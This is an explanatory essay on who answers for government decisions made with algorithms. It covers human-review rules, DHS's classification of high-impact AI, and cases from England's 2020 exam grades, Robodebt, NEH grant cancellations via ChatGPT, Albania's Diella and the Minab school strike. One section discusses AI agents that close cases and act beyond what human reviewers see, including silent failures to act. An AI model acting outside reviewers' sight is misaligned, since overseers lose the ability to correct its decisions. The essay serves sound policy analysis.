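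Pressure on reviewers does not always make them defer. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka and colleagues (2000) in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Reviewers who expect to explain the whole decision have a reason to study the evidence, but if they expect questions only when they override the algorithm, they have a reason to avoid doing so.

### Rules that depend on the reviewer

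Governments rely on human reviewers to catch errors, whether or not the reviewers can do so. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that prescribe some human role in decisions made with algorithms. They include laws and bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings about controversial risk tools. Green searched for the documents instead of drawing a representative sample, so the counts describe only his collection, not government policy in general.

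| What the policy demands | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision "solely" by automated means, or extra protection against one | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People are bad at judging which outputs to override |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and the usual aids do not reliably work |

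Green concludes that most research gives little reason to expect reviewers to oversee algorithms effectively. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations can raise people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. The task is also contradictory, because an agency buys a tool for predicting better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find the tool's mistakes.

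The Allegheny workers show that this contradiction does not always prevent useful oversight, and Green mentions an earlier study of them as an exception. Someone who has heard the phone call may spot a mistake even if they are no better than the tool at predicting risk from records. A reviewer who sees only the data that went into the score can add much less. Green's evidence on overrides also depends partly on what counts as an error, because a judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may be disagreeing with the policy behind the threshold rather than misjudging the risk.

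Green also claims that these policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In the Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence because the trial court would have imposed it without the score. Green answers that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it still carries the dangers that worried the court. Allegheny County similarly told the public to expect "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own judgement.

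Some of the guidance in the survey treats very rare overrides as a sign that the process is effectively automated. An agency can therefore cite frequent overrides as proof of working oversight and rare ones as proof of accuracy, without checking whether the decisions were right. Green supports the claim about legitimacy with cases like these, which show how courts and agencies argue but not how many tools an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised human review. He proposes requiring agencies to justify a tool publicly before they adopt it.

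### What outside overseers receive

Suppose an office refuses someone benefits and explains only that they scored 68 when the threshold was 70. The score is the result of weighing facts about the applicant, but it isn't a reason for the refusal because it doesn't show which facts counted against them or why those facts mattered. A court reviewing the refusal must find out what the tool predicts, which data it used, and whether the caseworker considered anything else.

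It must also find out who chose the threshold of 70, because different people answer to different overseers. Voters can remove legislators who wrote the threshold into law. A court or legislature can question an agency manager who picked it to fit a budget. A vendor that set it as a default may answer only to the agency, under a contract the public cannot read. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that turning need into a predicted cost, or opportunity into an eligibility threshold, involves contestable choices about values. By the time an applicant receives the score, those choices look like facts about the applicant.

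Allegheny's rule about supervisors illustrates this. Each point on its scale covers about 5% of the children in the data, so scores of 18 or more cover about 15%. Lowering the cut-off to 17 would cover about 20%, or a third more children, even if nothing about any family had changed. A parent told only that the system had flagged the case could not tell how much of the flag was due to the family's history and how much to the county's choice of cut-off.

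Some people never learn that they have been scored. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, used a "Hurricane Score" from 1 to 5 to predict whether someone would evade the authorities while their immigration case was pending. Tech Policy Press reported, citing an official inventory, that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would not notify the person or their lawyer of the score. A lawyer who does not know about a score can hardly challenge errors in it, such as the use of another person's record.

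### The two-way defence

When someone asks who is responsible, the official can point to the tool and the agency can point to the official, as in the earlier example of the caseworker in a moral crumple zone. Both may be telling the truth, but the caseworker has not given an independent judgement, the agency has not defended its tool, and neither has explained why a particular applicant lost a benefit.

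Agencies also use both halves of this defence. Green describes an algorithm for deciding what help job seekers should get, which Austria's Public Employment Service promoted as objective and precise. When critics raised its limitations, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, and said that facial recognition had not failed. The investigation was poor, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A department that uses such a system depends almost entirely on its detectives to prevent false arrests, and its leaders chose that arrangement. The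 case shows only how an agency can deflect blame, since Green does not report that the detective tried to blame the software.

### Human review at the Department of Homeland Security

The same argument can determine which safeguards a tool needs. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memo, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact AI, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, ensure suitable human oversight, and offer affected people human review and an appeal where appropriate. OMB presumes that certain uses, including many in policing and immigration, are high-impact, but an agency can determine in writing that a particular use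 does not meet the definition.

According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), DHS's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. For most of the 46, DHS reasoned that the AI supported a decision without being the principal basis for it.

This reasoning predates the present administration. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* (January 2025) found it in an inventory that DHS prepared under a Biden-era memo with a similar test. DHS had decided that a system for telling people, animals and vehicles apart at the border did not affect rights, because an agent reviewed its output before deciding what to do. Just Security objected that the memo's definition refers to "a" principal basis, so an output need only be an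 important factor in the decision, not the main one.

Under OMB's text, a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the text does not support a general exemption for tools with a human reviewer. But OMB accepts in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. DHS may therefore exclude a tool whose output plays only a minor part in the decision, but having a reviewer does not prove that the part is minor.

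The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, drew this distinction more explicitly. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), a memo from the office's director, advises that claiming human review does not by itself take a tool out of the high-impact class. The output is a principal basis for the decision if officials ratify it without examining the underlying record, but generally not if an official independently reviews the record and justifies the decision from it. The memo covers only hiring and gives the office's own view, so it does not bind DHS's immigration work. It also relies on what officials document, and an official swayed by the output can still write a reason that sounds independent.

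In the opinion article *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls human review a loophole, arguing that nobody can judge a case independently of an output they have already seen. But OMB's definition of a high-impact tool requires more than some influence on a decision. If any influence were enough, almost every tool would qualify. Froude's claim that DHS has declined to classify its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact is also too sweeping. DHS gave that label to Mobile Fortify, a face and fingerprint matching app that immigration agents use, and to the Hurricane Score. It labeled the score high-impact even though its AI chief had written in a 2024 letter that the score only informed human decisions (Fortune, 2024).

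Froude's example of surveillance towers is stronger. The towers scan the border and alert agents when they detect what looks like a person. DHS says they are not high-impact because "the AI merely alerts to the presence of an item". An agent can check an alert fairly easily by looking at the image, which is more realistic than checking a risk score. But the alerts also determine where agents look and may go, and agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so their review doesn't cover anything the system misses. In 2022, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the DHS agency that guards the border, said it expected autonomous systems to reduce the number of people needed to monitor surveillance (Defense One, 2026).

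The dispute over another tool, ELITE, is about what its output does. According to FedScoop, DHS excluded ELITE because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. But Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* reports that ICE uses ELITE, which includes confidence scores, to identify targets and direct enforcement. If officers use an address from ELITE to choose which door to knock on, that address could well be a principal basis for their visit. The inventory entry alone doesn't show how much officers rely on it.

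An agency can exclude a tool from the high-impact class because people supposedly review its output, and the memo then no longer requires the agency to train those people or ensure suitable oversight. Outsiders may also lose information. DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that CBP had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and had erased the risk information it had previously published about the tool.

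Other changes were more defensible. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. It also moved an airport screening tool up to the high-impact class, and ICE retired the Hurricane Score. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's requests for comment on either inventory, so its written justifications are its only answer to these criticisms.

### When no single recommendation exists to review

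All these arguments depend on a reviewer being able to see an output and accept or reject it. With AI agents, which carry out a series of steps toward a goal without waiting for approval of each one, the reviewer may not get that chance. An agent handling benefit claims might choose which records to request, which discrepancies to pursue and which claims to close. A caseworker who reads the agent's final summary can disagree with its conclusion, but may not know that the agent never requested the document that would have changed it.

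Suppose such an agent searches 10,000 claims for fraud, closes 9,900 and refers 100 to a caseworker, who rejects two of the referrals. The agreement rate is 98%, but it covers only the 1% of the agent's decisions that the caseworker reviewed. OMB recognises this danger. Its list of ways AI can create risk includes an application that "silently declines to take an action".

The amount of material can make fuller review impossible. Lawfare reports that ICE planned to hire nearly 30 contractors to monitor social media around the clock, and had obtained access to an AI platform that can analyse more than 8 billion posts a day. At full capacity, the platform would analyse over 260 million posts a day for each contractor. The contractors could read only what the software selected, so its selection rules would decide most cases before a person was involved.

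Overriding an agent is also a bigger step than overriding a risk score. A judge who rejects a score changes one decision, but an official who distrusts an agent may have to stop the whole system or undo actions it has already taken, such as suspending a payment. Stopping the system creates a visible backlog that managers can blame on the official, while letting it run spreads any errors over many cases in which nobody made a distinct choice. The official may therefore have a stronger reason to stay silent than when reviewing a single recommendation, though the field studies described so far all concern tools that produce an output for each case.

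In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) imagines a city that lets one platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The platform sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents there, and the platform sends still more. No single step is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain how the platform weighed one goal against another. Of the real systems Santoro mentions, those that adjust traffic signals in Los Angeles and New York fit the argument better than the Allegheny hotline, where a worker still decides about each call.

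In a city like Santoro's, an official under criticism could say that the system had worked as designed, within settings the city had approved, but could no longer say that a tool had recommended the decision. Residents would complain to the mayor about current patrols, but the people responsible for the platform's goals might have set them years earlier, in a contract few residents had read.

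## What happened when decisions were publicly attributed to an algorithm?

In England, Australia and the United States, inquiries and court records traced decisions associated with an algorithm back to choices officials had made. Albania's prime minister promised that an AI would keep corruption out of public contracts. After a missile strike on a school in Iran, commentators blamed AI, although the officials responsible had not.

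| Case | Main human choice | Who could have changed the result | Who pointed to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Keep grades close to those of earlier years | Ministers and the exam regulator | The prime minister, afterwards |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Treat average income as actual income | Ministers and senior officials | Mostly critics, through the nickname |
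| US humanities grants, 2025 | Cancel nearly all recent grants | Two officials from outside the agency | Government lawyers, in court |
| Albania's AI "minister", 2025 | Present software as a minister | The public bodies that award contracts | The prime minister, in advance |
| School strike in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Strike a site listed on old intelligence | Military planners and commanders | Commentators |

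### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the spread of grades as similar as possible to that of previous years. Teachers' predictions would have broken this rule by giving an A or A* to about 38% of entries at A-level, the exams that decide university places, compared with about 25% in 2019. Williamson's direction therefore meant in advance that many pupils would get lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

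Ofqual asked each school to predict its pupils' grades and rank the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, its model used the ranking and ignored the predictions. It took the grades that earlier pupils at the school had earned in the subject, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in previous exams, and assigned them in rank order. In a class of 20 at a school where a tenth of pupils usually get an A, the top two would get an A and the third a B, even if the teacher was sure the third deserved better. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions, because the school's past results were a poor guide to how so few pupils would do. Such classes are more common in private schools, where the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points in comprehensive schools.

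On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades in England came out lower than teachers had predicted. No reviewer could override a grade that looked wrong. Schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, and pupils could not challenge their place in the ranking. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual let pupils keep the teacher's grade if it was higher.

Later that month Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. The algorithm had followed its instructions, though "mutant" suggested otherwise. It gave an A or A* to about 28% of entries, close to the 2019 figure that Ofqual had been asked to preserve in the direction.

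Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave a parliamentary committee a different account in September. He said Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and Williamson then decided on calculated grades without consulting it further. He said the fundamental mistake was to believe that the public would ever accept them. Taylor had an interest in defending Ofqual, which had designed both the treatment of small classes and the narrow appeals. But Williamson's written direction supports him on the main point, that the limit on grades was government policy.

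Ofqual's chief regulator resigned in August, and the government removed the most senior civil servant in the education department. Williamson kept his post for another year. Some students had lost university places before the reversal. Ofqual had published its method and the government had published its direction, so anyone could compare the prime minister's phrase with what the model was designed to do.

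### Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname of an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. Anyone could do its central calculation by hand. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight of that year.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging their annual income of A$26,000 gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would then treat them as having hidden income and owing money. The law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight, so for anyone with irregular work the average was very weak evidence of a debt.

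Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but they had usually also looked for payslips or asked employers. Under the new scheme, the department made recipients disprove the figure themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. This let the department pursue far more people. Staff had handled about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and by late 2016 the automated system was handling about that many a week.

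A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes found in 2023 that officials had known of the legal problem before the scheme began. In 2014 a lawyer in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Early the next year the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the proposal would need new legislation. The version that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Holmes found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected this finding.

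Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services, did nothing of substance when she learned of information that exposed the illegality. In Holmes's view, another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. Tudge denied this. In 2024 a separate inquiry concluded that 12 current and former public servants had broken the civil service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

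Ministers mostly defended the debts as correct and blamed recipients rather than the software. Tudge warned on television that people who owed money might end up in prison. The name Robodebt came from critics, who had good reason to use it, since automation had removed the staff who might have noticed that a debt was absurd. But the name is misleading in one respect, because a clerk who divided annual income by 26 and demanded repayment would have been acting just as unlawfully, and more accurate software would not have made averaging legal.

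Several people had the chance to stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful.

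By then the government had demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis. It later repaid the money it had collected and settled a class action. Families told the commission about relatives who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The written advice did not protect anyone while it stayed inside the departments, but Holmes later used it to show who had received which warning.

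### The cancelled humanities grants

An American case best documents a language model's exact role, because the court obtained the prompt, the spreadsheets and the emails. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions learned that they had lost grants, together worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) declared the cancellations unlawful and unconstitutional in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

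President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated the DEI connection of each grant awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable. They passed the list to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body that Trump had created to cut spending. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and compiled a list of the "Craziest Grants".

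Fox then pasted the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable" into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a yes or no followed by an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold, and ChatGPT found connections in unlikely projects. It counted a grant to digitise old Boston Pops recordings on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion, and an edition of ancient Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants. That is possible, but nobody tested it, for instance by giving ChatGPT the same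 descriptions with a neutral question.

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered less than the prompt suggests. Of the grants that DOGE cancelled, 1,057 had a DEI label and more than 340 did not. DOGE spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, asked Fox to let projects continue where the spreadsheet's explanation made clear they had nothing to do with DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused. If a "no" from ChatGPT did not save a grant, it mainly supplied reasons for a decision the two men would have made anyway.

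The law gave the chair the power to award grants, but required the chair to consider the advice of a council of experts first. But McDonald wrote to Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox had told him the day before that there was pressure "from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written some of the explanations. When he was shown examples under oath, he agreed that several made no sense.

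The cancellation letters said that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and did not mention ChatGPT. They carried McDonald's name, but DOGE staff had drafted them, typed his signature and sent them from addresses outside the NEH. The decisions were therefore first falsely attributed to a person, and recipients would hold McDonald responsible although he had objected to some of the cancellations and could not stop them. His position resembles a moral crumple zone, except that he was absorbing blame for two colleagues from another office more than for a machine. He did let them use his name, and he later testified that he had been "the final decider", which McMahon did not believe.

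The decision record that the government first gave the court contained 27 documents. None explained how the grants were chosen or mentioned DOGE's role or the use of AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest of the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. Had the plaintiffs accepted the first set, the court would have reviewed a decision attributed to McDonald and based on reasons he had not given.

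The government used ChatGPT as a defence only once it had to answer for the cancellations. By McMahon's account, its lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination against particular viewpoints. She rejected this argument, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation and kept the grant.

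The passages McMahon quotes from the government's brief are milder than her summary. They describe Fox as using ChatGPT only to bring out context and "inform" the explanations, and Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". This resembles the Homeland Security defence that an output merely supports a human decision. If ChatGPT only informed Fox, then Fox made the classifications, and the government cannot also blame them on ChatGPT.

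The cancellations hurt the grant holders most. One of them, the writer Elizabeth Kadetsky, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job for a project it then stopped funding. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations, but she awarded no damages and did not require it to pay the grants immediately. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the NEH has begun restoring the grants.

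This ruling shows that when an official writes the question for an AI and adopts its answer, a court has good grounds to treat that answer as the official's own. It does not settle how courts will treat every official who relies on AI, because cancelling grants for the views they express would have been unconstitutional even if Fox had read every application himself.

### Albania's AI "minister"

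In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the cabinet member responsible for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama said Diella would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". Corruption in procurement is an old problem in Albania and an obstacle to its plans to join the European Union.

Diella, which the state's information technology agency developed with Microsoft, had launched that January as an assistant on the government's website, helping people find services and obtain official documents. That task is very different from choosing a company to build a road, where somebody must decide how much weight to give price, quality and past performance.

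The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but did not make Diella itself a minister. Under Albanian law, ministries, municipalities and other public buyers remained responsible for running their own tenders and signing the contracts. Rama said that decisions would move to Diella step by step, but Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would stop someone from manipulating the system. The announcement therefore did not establish that Diella had awarded a contract, or who would answer for one it recommended.

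In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the information technology agency placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegation was unproven and did not concern Diella's own decisions, but it shows the weakness in Rama's promise. The people who write the software's criteria, choose its data or draft the tender can still take bribes, even though the software cannot. A losing bidder may also find it harder to accuse them if the government has declared the process incorruptible.

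Of the five cases, this one comes closest to setting up a shield before anything has gone wrong. Rama may have wanted cleaner contracts, publicity, or both. It would only become clear whether the promise protects anyone if a bidder challenged an award and officials answered that Diella had chosen the winner.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it.

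Suspicion soon fell on AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps plan attacks. It also used Anthropic's language model Claude, which was already in the news because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

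*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor on 18 March, gives a different account, based on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said that the compound had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. Reviewers who checked the list shortly before the attack would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new images with old ones. Some of these sources were describing how the military normally chooses targets, not what they had seen at Minab.

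Later reports gave AI a larger part. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September that drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. They described several failures:

- An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database.
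- The Pentagon had cut the staff who work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site.
- Staff used Maven to do in minutes what had once taken hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It did not.

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a function to Maven that checks for signs that a target should be disqualified. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That may be compatible with Semafor's account, since a system that draws on an old list can recommend sites already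 on it. Both Albergotti's verdict that the early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong" and the claim that AI caused the strike now look too confident.

Erfan's headline shows how such a claim spreads. The article lists staff cuts and outdated intelligence alongside reliance on AI, and notes that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment while the investigation continued. Officials who tell a reporter that colleagues relied too much on a tool are criticising those colleagues, and perhaps whoever set the pace. "Pentagon blames AI" presents this as the Pentagon accusing the software, although the Pentagon has published no finding.

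In public, American officials did not use AI as an excuse. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame for the school strike. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the office of the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had referred questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation. Central Command received the findings of an independent investigation in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official said the later delay was because the failures went back years and needed further study. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

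A public argument about AI can help officials in this position even if they didn't start it. While people debate whether a machine chose the school, nobody has to explain why the 2019 correction had no effect, who cut the civilian-harm team or who decided to hit 1,000 targets in a day. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 and one on a misidentified family group in 2021. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake", presenting avoidable deaths as misfortune without blaming an algorithm.

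Nobody has measured how much attention the argument about AI diverted, though the worry is reasonable. Within two weeks of the strike, journalists had reported that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. In one letter, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth both about AI and whether the Pentagon would investigate the strike as a war crime. Interest in AI may even have kept the story in the news longer.

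"Human error" can mislead in the same way, because it suggests a careless analyst when that analyst may have been working from a database others had failed to correct, at a speed others had ordered. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) points out that even if AI did use old data, military planners choose which data such a system uses and can set it to flag old entries. Whether the software or an analyst misidentified the building, somebody was responsible for how the two worked together. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, outsiders cannot say who that was, and the families have no official account of why their children died.

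### What case reports can and cannot show

Case reports are useful for establishing what people did and in what order. A survey could not have uncovered Fox's prompt or the legal advice on averaging, and letters signed by the NEH's acting chair would have looked normal in an analysis of override rates. Case reports also show how an attribution can change over time. DOGE kept its use of ChatGPT hidden until the government had to defend the cancellations, and Johnson blamed a "mutant algorithm" only after his government had abandoned its results.

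Nothing in the evidence described here shows an official choosing an algorithm to escape blame. Williamson wanted to prevent grade inflation, the Australian government wanted to save money, and Fox wanted to cancel grants quickly. Each may also have welcomed some protection from blame, but the documents do not establish this.

Five cases also cannot show how common the practice is. If courts and inquiries exposed three agencies that cited algorithms to avoid blame, the published reports would be the same whether 20 agencies did so or 2,000. The known cases are also unusual. Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people, English pupils could protest together on the same day, and the grant holders had national associations to sue for them. A single family that loses a benefit rarely has any of these advantages.

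The selection of cases also overrepresents officials whom the algorithm failed to protect. If people accept that the system decided, nobody sues, opens an inquiry or looks for the prompt, so cases in which an algorithm protected an official completely are the least likely to be documented.

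## When is it right to let a formula carry the decision?

A formula can rightly carry a decision when the body that chose it did so openly and has to answer for it, outsiders can test it, and someone can make exceptions. Officials who decide without a formula also make mistakes, and fear of blame may cause some of them, so the failures in England, Australia and the United States don't prove that a formula should never protect officials from blame.

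### When human judgement does worse

The strongest evidence for limiting discretion comes from bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A risk tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

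Some overrides show only that a judge wants to jail more people, or fewer, than the tool's designers did. The researchers separated this preference from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 then miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

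The 80 defendants the algorithm would release include some the judge jailed, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. But the court's shifts matched judges with defendants almost at random, so different judges saw similar people. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct varied between strict and lenient judges for all defendants below a given score, then extended the trend to the point where a judge would release all of them. This gave them an estimated misconduct rate for the whole group, including those in jail.

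By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than random selection would have, though that figure is much less certain. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants the judges released, and would have been an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents, nearly 15 per 100 defendants rather than about 13, because the judges released only 83% of them.

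The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The judges most likely to be in this group overrode the tool about as often as the rest, and the defendants involved looked similar in the data the tool used, so a manager could not find these judges by counting overrides. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict skill, though former police officers were less likely to be in the better group. The two groups seem to differ in how they used information the tool lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

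These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn what the tool had missed, unlike the Allegheny workers who had heard the phone call. The law also gave them a single aim, to release most people while keeping misconduct low. A sentencing judge may also consider punishment or mercy, so departing from a risk score at sentencing is not necessarily a mistake. The comparison tests how well the algorithm ranks defendants, not whether the city set the right threshold.

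### Protection and equal treatment

As described earlier, judges in this city made harsher bail decisions after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a violent crime. The change came from the less skilled judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The more skilled judges showed no clear change. Fear of blame may have caused the drop.

A recommendation that judges can cite might make them less likely to decide out of fear of blame. Albright found that Kentucky's judges granted lenient bail more often once the law recommended it. If they had been demanding money from low-risk people out of fear, being able to cite the recommendation did some good. But a harsh recommendation also protects a judge who follows it from blame, so the benefit depends on whether the recommendation is right.

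Officials can also be protected from punishment and still have to explain themselves. The essay *Accountability sinks* describes Robin Wascher, an air traffic controller in Los Angeles who in 1991 cleared a jet to land on a runway where a smaller plane was waiting. Thirty-five people died. Wascher told her supervisor what she thought had happened and later testified at the official hearings, and nobody punished her. Her colleagues said any of them could have made the same mistake, and the inquiry looked at the tower's faulty radar and distracting extra duties. Wascher's protection made it easier for her to explain fully what had happened, while an official who uses an output as a shield escapes blame by explaining less.

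Fixed rules also make favouritism harder. In an interview with the magazine Triple Canopy, Porter warned that officials who hand out welfare by their own sense of need may respond to the suffering of people close to them. This is especially bad for applicants whom others see as different. Following a strict rule, Porter said, "enforces a kind of equality". If the agency publishes the rule, anyone can compare two similar applicants or question an assumption, as the railroads did with the Corps of Engineers' cost-benefit figures.

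### Danaher on tragic choices

These arguments still leave somebody responsible for the result, but Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that sometimes nobody should be. A responsibility gap occurs when an autonomous machine causes harm and neither the machine nor any person is properly responsible for it. Danaher thinks we should welcome some of these gaps, while most philosophers who write about them want to close them or deny that they exist.

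The argument begins with choices in which moral duties conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. A doctor with two dying patients, one aged 80 and one aged 50, may have time to save only one. The doctor's duty to the other patient remains, whichever one is saved. Danaher takes this point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared conflicts of duty with conflicts of desire. Someone who gives up a summer in New York for a beach holiday may still wish they had gone to New York, whereas someone who is unsure whether their wedding was on a Friday can check a calendar and drop the false belief.

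People cope with such choices by pretending there is no conflict, by deciding and living with the guilt, or by handing the choice to somebody else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, as when social media companies pay moderators to look at disturbing posts all day. Danaher assumes that a machine feels no distress. But using one brings relief only if people accept that nobody has to answer for how it resolved the conflict. Otherwise the guilt and blame return to whoever decided to use it.

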